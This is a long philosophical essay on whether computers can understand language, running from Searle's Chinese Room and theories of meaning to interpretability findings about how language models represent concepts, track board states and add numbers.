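A robot with silicon neurons contains billions of chips that send signals to one another, so even a perfect set of these neurons would not be a simulation. An ordinary computer that simulates a brain has a few processors and a large memory. Searle thought a simulation of this second kind was plainly different from the real thing. Nobody expects a simulated storm to leave us drenched, or a simulation of lactation to produce milk, so he asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

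The examples show only that a simulation can lack some properties of the thing it simulates. A simulation with the right causal pattern shares any property that is an organisational invariant, as adding seems to be, whereas wetness depends on water. Pylyshyn objected to the comparison with milk for the same reason. Milk is a substance with a particular chemistry, and reference doesn't seem to be a substance. The replacement arguments try to settle whether mental states are more like milk or more like adding, and the storm example alone doesn't support either answer.

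As Copeland noticed, Searle also breaks his own rule, which is that you can't infer that a simulation has an ability from the fact that the original has it. In 1990, Searle argued that a neural network wouldn't understand Chinese because the man in the room could simulate the network without understanding Chinese. He is inferring that the original lacks an ability because the simulation lacks it. The same reasoning would imply that real storms don't make anyone wet, because simulated storms don't. This inference is the contrapositive of the one his rule forbids, so if one is invalid, the other is too.

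Copeland finds this mistake only in Searle's attack on neural networks. The original argument doesn't need the inference, because the man in the room manipulates symbols himself, just as the machine would, rather than simulating a machine that does. An exact simulation of a computation is that computation, whereas a simulated storm is not a storm. Supporters of the brain simulator reply can use this point only if the brain's mental work is computation. Otherwise they need the second claim, about organisation, to argue from the brain to its simulation.

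They also need to show that the simulation has the organisation. Chalmers extends his series of cases to argue for this. First, a tiny person replaces each neuron, reading its inputs and sending its outputs. The workers then gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one worker runs everything from the notes. The result is very nearly the Chinese Room with a brain simulation as its program. If the marks on paper still affect one another in the pattern of the original neurons, the fading argument applies to every stage, and the final system is conscious. The worker doesn't share its experiences, because he only helps the marks affect one another.

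One could merge Robot's chips in the same way, until one processor updated a memory with an entry for every neuron. Tononi would object that merging the chips makes consciousness disappear, because the physical parts no longer affect one another as the neurons did. But he would then have to say whether it disappears suddenly or fades, just like someone who thinks silicon matters. A real worker would also be much slower than a brain, and Chalmers concedes that you can't plug a slow part into a fast system. Chalmers would have to slow down the whole brain first, and assume that this alone doesn't destroy its experiences.

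### From consciousness to understanding

Pylyshyn imagines a patient who stops *meaning* anything, while Chalmers imagines a man, Joe, who stops *experiencing* things properly. The later arguments are about experience, so someone who accepts them still has to explain why a conscious copy of a Chinese speaker would understand Chinese.

Replacing "experience" with "understanding" in the fading argument would be risky. Joe is implausible because people are normally good judges of how things look and sound to them. They are worse judges of whether they understand something, so a person halfway along the series who wrongly thought he understood Chinese would be less surprising than Joe.

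It is better to ask what else understanding could require. If understanding requires only abilities, such as drawing inferences and answering questions, a copy with the same organisation has them, and qualia don't matter. If it requires both abilities and conscious experience, the copy has both if Chalmers is right. In either case, the defender must also claim that understanding requires nothing outside the system's present organisation.

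Dretske, who thought that beliefs need the right history, would deny that. If surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time, he keeps his history, but a newly built copy does not have that history. If words get their meaning from causal contact with the world, the patient keeps that contact too, while a simulation on an isolated computer may lack it. These requirements are easy to miss in replacement stories, because the patient's brain changes while his past and surroundings stay the same.

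### What one copied brain would establish

Chalmers claims only that organisation produces experience under the actual laws of nature, for two reasons. First, fading and dancing qualia seem intelligible, so they may occur in worlds with other laws. Second, both arguments start from the fact that we are conscious, which we know from experience, not logic. So even if fading and dancing qualia were contradictory, it would follow only that any system with the same organisation as a conscious system is also conscious, not that brains had to be conscious.

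The argument from copying therefore supports lawful sufficiency at most. Let *P* be a program that simulates a particular Chinese speaker's brain. If all three claims hold and understanding depends on nothing outside the system, then *P* produces understanding wherever it runs under the actual laws of nature. The two weaker claims also follow if those laws allow a digital computer big and fast enough to run *P*. If understanding also needs a body or a past, only the two weaker claims follow.

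Success with *P* would reveal little about programs of other designs. Someone who photocopies a proof she can't follow has a valid proof, but doesn't know which lines are essential or whether a shorter proof exists. Similarly, engineers who copied a brain neuron by neuron might not know which features had produced the understanding. Organisational invariance implies that the same organisation is enough for the same mental states, but not that it is necessary for understanding, so it doesn't settle whether a machine organised differently understands. SAM's organisation is nothing like a brain's, so anyone who thinks that it or a better program of its kind could understand a story needs a reason that doesn't depend on resemblance to a brain.

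## The case from theories of meaning

Schank's machines could answer questions about a customer's hamburger. A theory of meaning would give the conditions for a state inside such a machine to be about hamburgers. It has to explain how any state, whether a pattern of charges in a memory chip or of activity in a brain, comes to stand for one thing rather than another. A machine that met these conditions wouldn't also have to resemble a brain for its states to have meaning.

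Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics seems to rule this out from the start. He called the premise a "simple logical truth" in his 1990 lecture on whether the brain is a digital computer. Formal logic appears to support him. A logician first sets rules for combining symbols and deriving new strings from old ones, and only afterwards assigns the symbols a meaning, if at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle wrote in 1989 that symbols have no meaning "except insofar as someone outside the system gives it to them".

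But the states of a running computer, unlike symbols on a page, cause one another. The Encyclopedia compares this to a toaster. If a light slice of bread counts as 0 and a dark slice as 1, the toaster rewrites 0s as 1s, but nobody is puzzled about how this syntax produces toast, because heat browns the bread. A defender of machine understanding can similarly look for meaning in causal relations. She can deny Searle's premise and argue that the causal relations a program sets up inside a machine are enough for meaning. Or she can accept the premise and add something that no program contains, such as a camera or the machine's history.

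Margaret Boden took the first course in 1988, arguing that programs aren't pure syntax, because their instructions make machines do things, and that this gives them "a toehold in semantics". The toehold is small, since an instruction to print the word "hamburger" may in some sense mean "print these nine letters" to the machine that executes it without being about food.

### A place in a network

Conceptual role semantics offers more. On this view, a state means *hamburger* because of its connections with the system's other states. It is linked to states for beef, buns and lunch, and it leads from "she ate a hamburger" to "she ate meat" but not to "she ate a hat". Schank's own definition of understanding was along these lines. In 1978 he said that SAM understood a story if it could build a linked causal chain of concepts representing what took place. (By 2015 he thought that no computer understands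 what you tell it.)

A machine would need enough of these states, connected in the right way. The connections are only a matter of which states lead to which others, so a program can specify all of them, and any machine that runs the program will have them. If meaning consists in these connections, and if having states connected this way is enough for understanding, then program sufficiency is true and Searle's premise is false.

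Rapaport defends a theory he calls syntactic semantics, which treats meaning as a relation between internal representations rather than, as is usual, between symbols and things. When you connect the word "hamburger" with the hamburger on your plate, he argues, your brain links a representation of the word to a representation of the food. A computer can also link one internal representation to another. Rapaport compares the operator in the Chinese Room to Helen Keller, who had been deaf and blind since infancy and grasped that a word spelled into one hand meant water while water ran over the other.

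Keller's case helps him less than it may seem, because real water caused one of her two representations. If the same two patterns had become linked in someone who had never touched water, it isn't clear that they would have been about water.

The view has other difficulties. A butcher and a lifelong vegetarian draw different conclusions from "there are hamburgers for lunch", so if every connection counts toward meaning, they mean different things by "hamburger". A defender has to say which connections matter, or accept that similar roles are enough for shared meaning. The same network of connections might also fit more than one subject. McCarthy thought that a long text rules out rival readings, but according to the Encyclopedia, Wakefield (2003) argues that computational accounts of meaning can't escape this kind of indeterminacy. If he is right, something outside the program must help determine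 what its states are about.

### Links to real hamburgers

According to causal theories, a state's meaning depends on its connection to things outside the system. Roughly, a state means *hamburger* if hamburgers cause it in the right way. Dretske started from the idea of information. A tree's rings carry information about its age whether or not anybody counts them, and a state in a brain or computer can carry information about hamburgers in the same way.

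The hard part is explaining mistakes. Suppose hamburgers cause a certain state in you, and so do veggie burgers in poor light. If the state means whatever causes it, then it means *hamburger or veggie burger in poor light*, and you were never wrong about the veggie burger. Fodor proposed that veggie burgers cause the state only because hamburgers do and veggie burgers look like them. If hamburgers stopped causing it, veggie burgers would stop too. But if cooks dyed all veggie burgers green, so that they no longer caused the state, hamburgers would still cause it. So the state means *hamburger*, and you are mistaken when a veggie burger causes it.

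On a theory like this, a computer would need sensors and internal states that depend on hamburgers in the right way to have states about hamburgers. The program alone can't guarantee that connection. Two machines could run the same program, one with input from a camera in a restaurant kitchen and the other with input from a random number generator, and only the first would have states about hamburgers. Hilary Putnam argued similarly in 1981 that if a brain lived in a vat and a computer simulated its world, its words "brain" and "vat" would not refer to brains or vats.

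On a causal theory, lawful sufficiency is false as well as program sufficiency, because the actual laws of nature allow both machines. The theory still supports computer understanding. Someone could defend the two sufficiency claims by counting the camera and the kitchen as part of what it takes to "run" the program, but then they would no longer be claims about programs.

### The robot reply

Critics at Yale suggested adding these links. According to their robot reply, a computer inside a robot that could see through a television camera and act with arms and legs would understand what SAM did not. It could learn what a hamburger is as a child does, by seeing one, helping to make one and hearing people talk about them. Boden, Dennett, Rey and the roboticist Hans Moravec have all endorsed versions of this reply at some point.

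Searle observed that the robot reply "tacitly concedes" that thinking involves more than manipulating symbols, because it adds causal relations with the outside world. Tim Crane, who arrived at a version of the reply himself in 1991, accepted this point.

Searle also argued that the addition would achieve nothing. He imagined the operator inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera, and some of those the operator hands back drive the motors, but the operator doesn't know this. When somebody holds a hamburger in front of the camera, he only gets more squiggles. He doesn't see the hamburger or intend to move the arm that picks it up. Searle concluded that the robot has no mental states and moves only because of its wiring and program.

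Searle's response to the robot reply shows that the operator learns nothing from the camera. But a causal theory of meaning doesn't require anybody to know about the link between a state and its cause. A photograph of Alan Turing is of Turing even if everyone who sees it thinks it shows somebody else. Your brain receives only electrical pulses from your eyes, and no part of it checks them against the object you're looking at. So if it is a good objection to robots that their sensors only add more symbols, it applies equally to people, whose eyes only add more pulses. Searle would answer that brains have causal powers that robots lack. That may be true, but he needs a separate argument for it.

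According to the Encyclopedia, Fodor agreed with Searle in *Searle on what only brains can do* (1980) that a link running through a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind, but denied that every other link must therefore be wrong too. If a friend watches a football match and passes you notes about it, you haven't seen the match, but it doesn't follow that nobody can. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right links were. He also needed to explain why a man who faithfully passes on every signal would break a connection that a wire would preserve.

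In 1991 Fodor argued that a system runs a program only if its symbols directly cause what happens next, with nobody in between, so the man in the room isn't running the program at all. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had received. This requirement does seem arbitrary, since clerks carried out programs by hand before there were electronic computers. A causal theorist can say more simply that the robot has states about hamburgers and the operator doesn't know about them. If the robot went on a rampage through Tokyo while the operator followed his rules, nobody would hold him guilty of the damage.

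Dennett asked what would happen if the robot were the operator's own body. Searle replied that an operator whose rules told him to pass the salt whenever somebody held up a certain sign would soon guess what the sign meant. He would then be learning Chinese, but from what he saw happening around him, which the program doesn't provide. Crane also thought that an operator who acted among Chinese people would soon realise what the symbols meant. Both examples make it plausible that contact with the world matters, but they don't show that a computer would benefit from it as a person does, because the operator already knows what salt is.

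### Symbol grounding

Harnad named the underlying difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would look up the word for hamburger and find only more Chinese words, which are themselves defined in Chinese. They could memorise the whole dictionary, including every connection between the words, without learning what any word is about. This is an objection to conceptual role semantics as well as to Schank's programs.

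Harnad's solution requires a system to recognise some of the things it can talk about, but not all of them, with its own senses. Once it can recognise beef and bread, and can tell when one thing is between two others, a description is enough to teach it "hamburger". He suggested that neural networks could learn to sort sensory input into categories, and that symbols could then attach to those categories. Simon and Eisenstadt similarly claimed that some existing programs understand, because those programs learned to associate words with things they detected through sensory input.

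Harnad's test for such a system is also more demanding than Turing's original test, which a machine can pass by being a good pen pal. To pass Harnad's robotic version, a machine must do everything we do with the things our words refer to, for as long as we can. For example, it must be able to tell a hamburger from a cheeseburger and cook one, as well as chat about them.

Harnad thinks the Chinese Room argument doesn't work against a robot like this. Searle can take over a computer's calculations, but he can't take over the camera, because reading the numbers a camera produces is not the same as being sensitive to light. Part of the system would remain outside him, so his failure to understand would no longer show that the whole system doesn't understand.

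How far this supports computer understanding depends on how much of the robot is a computer. If a digital computer does everything except detect light and turn the wheels, the robot's success would establish computer understanding. If circuits that don't run a program do most of the processing, its success would clearly establish only artefact understanding. In both cases, as Harnad says, computation wouldn't be all there is to the mind.

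### The right past

Other philosophers think that present links are not enough either. According to Ruth Millikan, inner states get their meaning from biological functions. A heart too diseased to pump blood still has the function of pumping it, because earlier hearts pumped blood and their owners survived to have offspring with hearts. Similarly, a frog's brain state may mean *food*, although a pellet can also trigger it, because the mechanism spread among frogs when the state led them to food.

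Humans did not evolve to recognise hamburgers, so an inner state has to acquire the function of indicating them through learning. In Dretske's account, a child has an inner state that tends to occur when hamburgers are nearby. Reaching out when it occurs gets her fed, so the state comes to control her reaching *because* it indicates hamburgers. From then on its function is to indicate them, and it fails at that function if a veggie burger triggers it. This explains mistakes without Fodor's comparison of one causal link with another.

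A machine would need a past in which its states acquired functions in this way. SAM had no such past, because programmers typed in its information about hamburgers. Dretske compared the states of such machines to counterfeit money, which may be identical to real money but comes from the wrong place.

Suppose one robot learns about hamburgers over several years, and an engineer copies its memory to a new robot. On Dretske's account, the new robot has learned nothing yet. On Millikan's account, the copy may inherit the original's functions if the engineer copied the states because they had worked, much as a newborn's heart has a function before it has pumped for long. A third robot whose memory matched by chance would have no functions on either account. The laws of nature allow this unlikely coincidence, so historical theories contradict lawful sufficiency and program sufficiency, but they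 support computer understanding for machines with the right past.

History may not matter this much. The chance duplicate would recognise hamburgers, cook them and answer questions about them as well as the first robot does. Anyone who insists that the duplicate has no idea what a hamburger is must be using "idea" in a sense that makes no difference to what it can do.

### Whether meaning is enough

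A machine can have states about hamburgers without understanding hamburgers, just as a photograph can depict a hamburger without understanding it. To understand them, the machine must at least use its states as people use theirs, to draw conclusions, answer questions and decide what to eat or cook. Even if a robot did all this, and its states meant just what a person's mean according to the best theory of meaning, Searle would still ask whether it is conscious.

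Searle distinguished original from derived intentionality. The German sentence "Es regnet" is about rain only because German speakers use it that way, so its intentionality derives from theirs. Your belief that it is raining has original intentionality, because it is about rain however anyone interprets it. He thought that a computer's states, like the sentence, have only derived intentionality, and that only states that are conscious or could become conscious have the original kind. In 1979 he wrote that only beings capable of conscious states can have intentional states, but added that he didn't know how to demonstrate this.

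By 1990 Searle had an argument that started from the claim that we always think of a thing under some aspect. A child may want a hamburger and be horrified at the idea of eating minced cow, although every hamburger in the shop is minced cow. Searle held that no facts about behaviour or about causal links with the world could settle which aspect she has in mind, since the links lead to the same object either way. He concluded that the difference has to lie in how things seem to her, or would seem if the thought became conscious. But a conceptual role theory can also distinguish the two thoughts. The child's state for *minced cow* has connections with her ideas of cows and slaughter that her state for *hamburger* lacks, and these connections don't obviously require consciousness.

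The philosopher Terry Horgan (2013) thinks the real moral of the Chinese Room is that original intentionality "requires the presence of internal states with intrinsic phenomenal character", meaning states that feel like something to have. Understanding often does have a feel. If two people hear the same news broadcast in French and only one knows the language, their experiences differ. But this shows only that a feeling usually accompanies understanding in people, and perhaps understanding could occur without it.

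The Encyclopedia gives a case that counts against Horgan. Suppose somebody asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you answer 12, but your conscious experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If experience determines what you understood, you misunderstood the question and still answered it correctly. If this happened all your life, nobody would ever find out, including you. It seems more natural to say that you understood the question and had a strange experience. Horgan could answer that such a case is impossible, because understanding can't be separated from the experience of it in this way. We also say that toddlers and dogs understand some words, though we haven't settled what their experience is like.

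Dennett accused Searle of confusing the claim that semantics can't come from syntax with the claim that "the consciousness of semantics" can't come from syntax. The operator isn't aware of any meaning in the symbols. To infer that they have no meaning, for him or for the system, Searle has to assume that nothing has meaning without awareness of it. Dretske's account of belief also seems to separate having a belief from being aware that you have it. Dennett's charge is fair against the 1980 paper, where Searle never argues for this assumption, but less fair against his later work, where he openly defended a connection between meaning and consciousness. Dennett thought that connection false, but one can reject it without accusing Searle of confusing the two claims.

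Harnad, who agrees with Searle about consciousness, thinks the force of the Chinese Room argument depends entirely on it. The operator can testify that he doesn't understand Chinese only if understanding is something people are conscious of. But if "semantics" includes consciousness, Searle has to prove a different premise, that syntax is not sufficient for conscious thought. The logician's distinction between symbols and their interpretation doesn't support that premise, because the distinction doesn't involve consciousness. So the premise, even if true, is no longer a simple logical truth.

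Requiring consciousness for understanding also gives defenders of machine understanding more to prove. If the proper use of meaningful states is enough for understanding, they need a correct theory of meaning and a machine that fits it. If consciousness is necessary, they must also show that the machine is conscious and that its consciousness is connected with its grasp of the words. A robot might feel warmth and pain as a dog does, yet make fluent remarks about hamburgers that involve no experience. If defenders rely on Chalmers's replacement arguments to show that the machine is conscious, they can claim at most lawful sufficiency, even if conceptual role semantics is true.

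### Whether a language model's words refer

A language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict how a text will continue. Many have learned mainly from words, so they look like Harnad's student with the Chinese dictionary. Philosophers have begun to ask whether the word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers when a model produces it.

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) explains how these models represent words. Each word, or piece of a word, becomes a long list of numbers, or a point in a high-dimensional space. The approach draws on an old idea in linguistics that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The numbers also change with the surrounding text, so "play" gets one representation in a sentence about children and another in a sentence about the theatre.

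The models represent a word by its relations to other words, which is close to what conceptual role semantics requires. The roles may still differ from those the words have for a human speaker. Schüle tests the models against the older theories of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, but allows that other theories may better fit how the models work. Frege distinguished a word's sense, the way it presents something, from its reference, the thing itself. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense but both refer to Venus. A rich network of relations between words is a better candidate for sense than for reference.

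For causal theories, much depends on whether the link between a word and what it refers to can run through other people. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could tell them apart. In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models. A model learns from texts whose history leads back to people who ate hamburgers and wrote about them, and this may be enough for the model's word to refer to hamburgers too. A critic can object that Putnam intended to use the word as other speakers do, and that it isn't clear whether a model intends anything. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, reference may require very little, since Putnam could refer to elms while knowing almost nothing about them.

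On historical theories, what a model's states mean depends on what they were selected for. Training strengthens whatever improves the model's predictions of text, so the job of its "hamburger" state may be to predict the word rather than to indicate the food. But developers usually train models further, for instance on people's judgments of their answers. If people reward true answers about hamburgers, some states may acquire the job of getting hamburgers right. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued along these lines in 2023. Schüle considers this later training less important because he thinks it controls a model's output without much changing how the model represents language.

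*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) draws on a different theory of meaning, from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which to assert something is to take on a commitment that other people can challenge. If a waiter tells you that the hamburger contains no nuts, you can ask how he knows, and hold him responsible if he is wrong. Fenoglio argues that a language model lacks the standing to take on such commitments. People decide whether its sentences are correct and answer for the results of relying on them, so the meaning comes from them. He thinks a more capable model would make no difference, because standing is a position in a social practice, and behaviour by itself cannot give a system that position.

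This resembles Searle's view that the meaning is all in the minds of the people who use the computer, except that the missing ingredient is responsibility to others instead of consciousness. The theory seems to explain assertion better than understanding. Nobody holds a two-year-old responsible for what she says about hamburgers, but she may still know what they are. Brandom's followers could reply that her parents already correct her and treat her as a beginner in the practice. On this theory too, a program isn't enough, since the same program could run where nobody treats it as a participant. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the standing that present models lack.

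## What working AI systems can show

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese Room in 2001 partly because the program it needs was so far beyond existing technology as to "amount to science fiction". Language models now converse in fluent Chinese on almost any subject, and some writers see this as evidence against Searle. Nonzero's newsletter essay *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* claims that such models have "fatally undermined" his argument.

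Working AI systems leave the Chinese Room argument much as it was. A language model works by multiplying and adding, which the operator in the room could do by hand. A model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, small by current standards, needs roughly 14 billion steps to produce each word or piece of a word. At one step a second, without sleep, that would take the operator and his successors about 440 years, and none of them would learn any Chinese by doing it.

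People can now examine the kind of program that Searle could only imagine. If one of these programs, running on a computer, understood Chinese, that would establish that a digital computer can understand, but it is hard to find out whether any of them does.

### Passing for a person

Turing let the judge see only typed text so that what a contestant is made of wouldn't affect the verdict. Block reads Turing as offering a behaviourist definition, on which to be intelligent is to be disposed to pass the test. One can also treat the test more modestly, as a source of evidence. Fluent conversation would then make it more likely that the contestant understands, but the judge could still be wrong.

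According to the other minds reply to Searle, our only evidence that other people understand Chinese is their behavior. If a computer behaves the same way, consistency seems to require us to credit it with understanding too.

Searle answered in 1980 that the problem is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He argued that he can't be attributing just computation and its output, because those can exist without the mental state. He added that "it is no answer to this argument to feign anesthesia", because psychologists presuppose that minds are real and knowable, as physicists do with physical objects.

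Searle was right that what understanding is and how we detect it are separate questions. But his reason for saying that computation can exist without understanding is the Chinese Room argument itself. If that argument fails, so does his answer to the demand for equal treatment. Critics add that presuppositions are sometimes false. If extraterrestrials landed and talked to us sensibly, most people would credit them with understanding long before anyone scanned their brains, and Searle would have to explain why a computer must meet a higher standard.

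One good explanation is that the same behaviour can be stronger evidence of understanding in one case than in another. If the extraterrestrials had learned English by trading with us and asking the names of things, it would be hard to explain their success unless they understood it. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text by people who understood what they were writing, so successful copying would also produce sentences that sound as if somebody understands them.

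A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of whether it understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT answered yes in 2024 when asked whether it understands English words. When the questioner brought up Searle's argument, it answered that the argument does apply to systems like ChatGPT, which lack genuine comprehension. Both opinions are common in the text such models learn from, and developers can train a model to favour either one.

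### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that takes copying to its limit. He argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. On this view, two systems could do exactly the same things, and would have done the same things in any other circumstances, yet differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent.

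In Block's example, programmers write out every sensible conversation that fits into a test of a fixed length. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly what the two have said so far, and prints the next line. The machine passes the test, but Block thought that all the intelligence was the programmers'. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised a similar objection to Turing's test in 1956.

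The table would be absurdly large. Suppose the test is in Chinese, uses 3,000 different characters and stops after 500 of them. There are 3,000 possibilities for each position, so the number of strings is:

3,000⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁷³⁹

Most 500-character strings are gibberish, and the programmers can leave those out. But even if only three characters, on average, could sensibly come next at each point, 3⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²³⁹, strings would remain. The machine needs only one reply to each thing the judge might type, so if the judge writes half the characters, the table needs 3²⁵⁰, or about 10¹¹⁹, entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so at one atom per entry, a table for a few minutes of conversation would take as many atoms as 10³⁹ such universes contain.

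If such a machine is possible in principle and understands nothing, then passing the test does not guarantee understanding. That would refute logical strong AI, the claim that every program that passes the test must understand, without relying on the Chinese Room. It would not refute program sufficiency.

Block's lookup table is a much weaker objection to treating behaviour as evidence. Nothing in our universe can hold a long, open conversation by looking up every reply, so anything that does hold one must work out at least some of its replies. The judge can therefore rule out Block's machine, though the system might still work out its replies by methods that fall well short of understanding.

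In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) turns this point into a definition. A judge can ask Searle's operator to multiply any two numbers, and no finite rulebook can list all the products, so the book must contain a method. Choi says a system memorises a subject if its description has to grow with the number of answers it can give, and *knows* the subject if a description of fixed length produces an unlimited number of correct and independent answers. By this standard, a short program for adding and carrying digits knows addition, but a circuit for adding numbers of up to 64 binary digits doesn't, even though it never makes a mistake, because longer numbers need more circuitry.

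Choi claims that this refutes Searle's premise about syntax and semantics for every subject in which we can specify the correct answers. But Choi defines meaning in such a subject as whatever arrangement of steps yields correct answers, and Searle granted from the start that the operator's answers would be correct. Anyone who doubts that a multiplication program knows what multiplication is will reject this definition.

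The difference between memorising and having a method still matters because real systems do both. Language models can store passages of their training text word for word. If that text included an exam's questions and answers, the model may be a small lookup table for that exam, and a perfect score would be little evidence that it has a method. To check for one, researchers can write new questions or examine the model's internal workings.

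### Simon and Eisenstadt's three programs

In the 2002 paper that separated logical from empirical strong AI, Simon and Eisenstadt compared the man in the Chinese Room to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to tap out the answers to sums with his hoof. Hans was picking up cues that his trainer gave without knowing it. They thought that watching the man closely would expose him too, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they didn't explain how, or how that would affect the argument.

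Simon and Eisenstadt took their definition of understanding from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A word's extension is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is, roughly, the condition a thing must meet for the word to apply. On this definition, understanding "hamburger" means having and using an intension that picks out hamburgers. Simon and Eisenstadt discussed three existing AI programs and argued that anyone who inspected the programs could see that they used appropriate intensions. Since nobody can inspect a person in this way, they considered understanding easier to establish in a machine than in a human. They called the evidence for empirical strong AI overwhelming.

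Few people were persuaded. A coin-sorting machine also applies a test that picks out the right things, but it doesn't understand money. The condition is too weak unless it also requires the system to do much more with a word than apply it. The method was sound, though, and it suits language models better than it suited people in 2002, because researchers can now record and change every number in a model as it runs.

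### Features, boards and clocks

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, bring together results from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. They start from an idea with a long history in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three levels:

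- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of one thing, such as a bridge's name, its nickname and a photograph of it.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects things with facts about them, and keeps track as the facts change.
- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that explains them all.

Their example of the first level is a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers looked for "features", which are directions in the space of numbers that Claude 3 Sonnet uses to represent text. They trained a second network to describe the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. One feature became active when the Golden Gate Bridge came up in English, in another language or in a picture. It reached its strongest values only for that bridge, so it wasn't just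 a feature for bridges or famous landmarks.

The team then held this feature at ten times its normal maximum. Before the change, a question about the model's physical form produced the reply that it was an AI and had none. Afterwards, the same question produced "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", followed by praise for its own beautiful orange colour.

This intervention is better evidence than the correlation, because it shows that the feature helps cause what the model prints about the bridge. Whether that means the feature represents the bridge depends on which theory of meaning is right. However, Beckmann and Queloz report that some features found this way don't carry over to new data, and that others may be statistical artefacts.

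The example for the second level is Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. In one test they removed every game with a certain opening move, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data. The model still produced legal moves in those games, so it wasn't repeating games it had memorised.

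To find out how it did this, the researchers trained a second network, called a probe, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity. The best probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. But the probe might have been working out the board itself from indirect clues in that activity, so the team changed the activity to make a black disc register as white. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. Later that year Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler probe was enough if it classified discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", which leaves less for the probe to work out itself.

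The third experiment is the most relevant to Block's machine because a lookup table would have been practical. Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny model to add numbers on a loop of 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than a full loop, so the answer is 13. There are only 12,769 such sums, and the training used only some of them.

At first the network memorised its training examples, and it soon got all of them right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. The researchers examined the network and worked out its method. It represents each number as a turn around a circle, so that 55 is 55/113 of a full turn. It adds two numbers by making one turn after the other, and anything beyond a full turn wraps round. Because neighbouring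 answers end up close together on the circle, the network does this on several circles at different speeds and combines the results.

The researchers also switched off parts of the network at different stages of training to see how well it did with only the memorised answers or only the new method. The new method had been forming for some time before accuracy jumped, and the jump came when the training procedure, which penalises large internal numbers, removed the memorised answers.

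So a system can begin as something like Block's table and later come to use a general method, and researchers can see the difference. It is less clear whether the system then *understands* addition. The hour hand of a clock also adds by turning. If it starts at 12 and moves forward nine hours and then five, it points to 2, by the same principle that the model uses, yet nobody says that the clock understands the principle. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that a clockmaker put the principle into the clock, whereas the model arrived at it by compressing many separate facts. That difference is important, but it concerns how the model got its method, and a copy of the finished model would work in the same way without having discovered anything.

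### A mixture of good and bad methods

Large models use both sophisticated and crude methods, often in parallel. When one version of Claude adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum at about 92, while others compute that its last digit is 5 and its last two digits are 95. Combining these results gives 95. Even the Othello model relies partly on shortcuts, such as favouring edge squares late in the game.

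A language model sometimes has a sound method for a task but answers using a worse one. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of a syllogism correctly, but other circuits respond to whether the content is plausible and can override it. Models are therefore less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than an argument about apples and fruit, although both are valid. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overruling their shortcuts. They compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and seldom talk to each other.

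This makes "Does the model understand?" a poor question unless we specify what it is supposed to understand and on which occasion. The same answer might come from a grasp of the principle, a memorised page or a lucky combination of shortcuts, and good performance overall doesn't show which of these produced a particular answer.

Psychologists had the same problem when they tested whether models can keep track of another person's beliefs. In a typical test, a character puts an object in one place, somebody moves it while she is away, and the child being tested has to say where she will look for it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews the results. In 2024 Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on such tasks, but the tasks came from published studies that were probably in its training data. Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know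 the study's purpose write forty new ones. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

Tomer Ullman modified a test in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" by making the bag transparent. Although the character could now see the popcorn, the older model GPT-3.5 often answered as though she believed the bag contained chocolate. This looks like pattern-matching, and Ullman concluded that these models probably do not understand other minds.

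But in 2025 Pi and colleagues found that many such errors disappeared when the story stated that a transparent bag lets the character see what is inside. They argue that the models could represent beliefs but, having never seen a bag, had failed to work out what follows from transparency. All these results concern models that newer ones have long since surpassed, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. They do show that both failures and successes are easy to misread.

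Puzzles that nobody can have memorised are a better test. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish "crystallised" understanding, which is fixed by training, from "fluid" understanding, which is the ability to find a new principle on the spot. They reported that the language models of the time usually did poorly at the second, as measured by ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. But they didn't take this as evidence against crystallised understanding, since a method fixed in training can still capture a principle.

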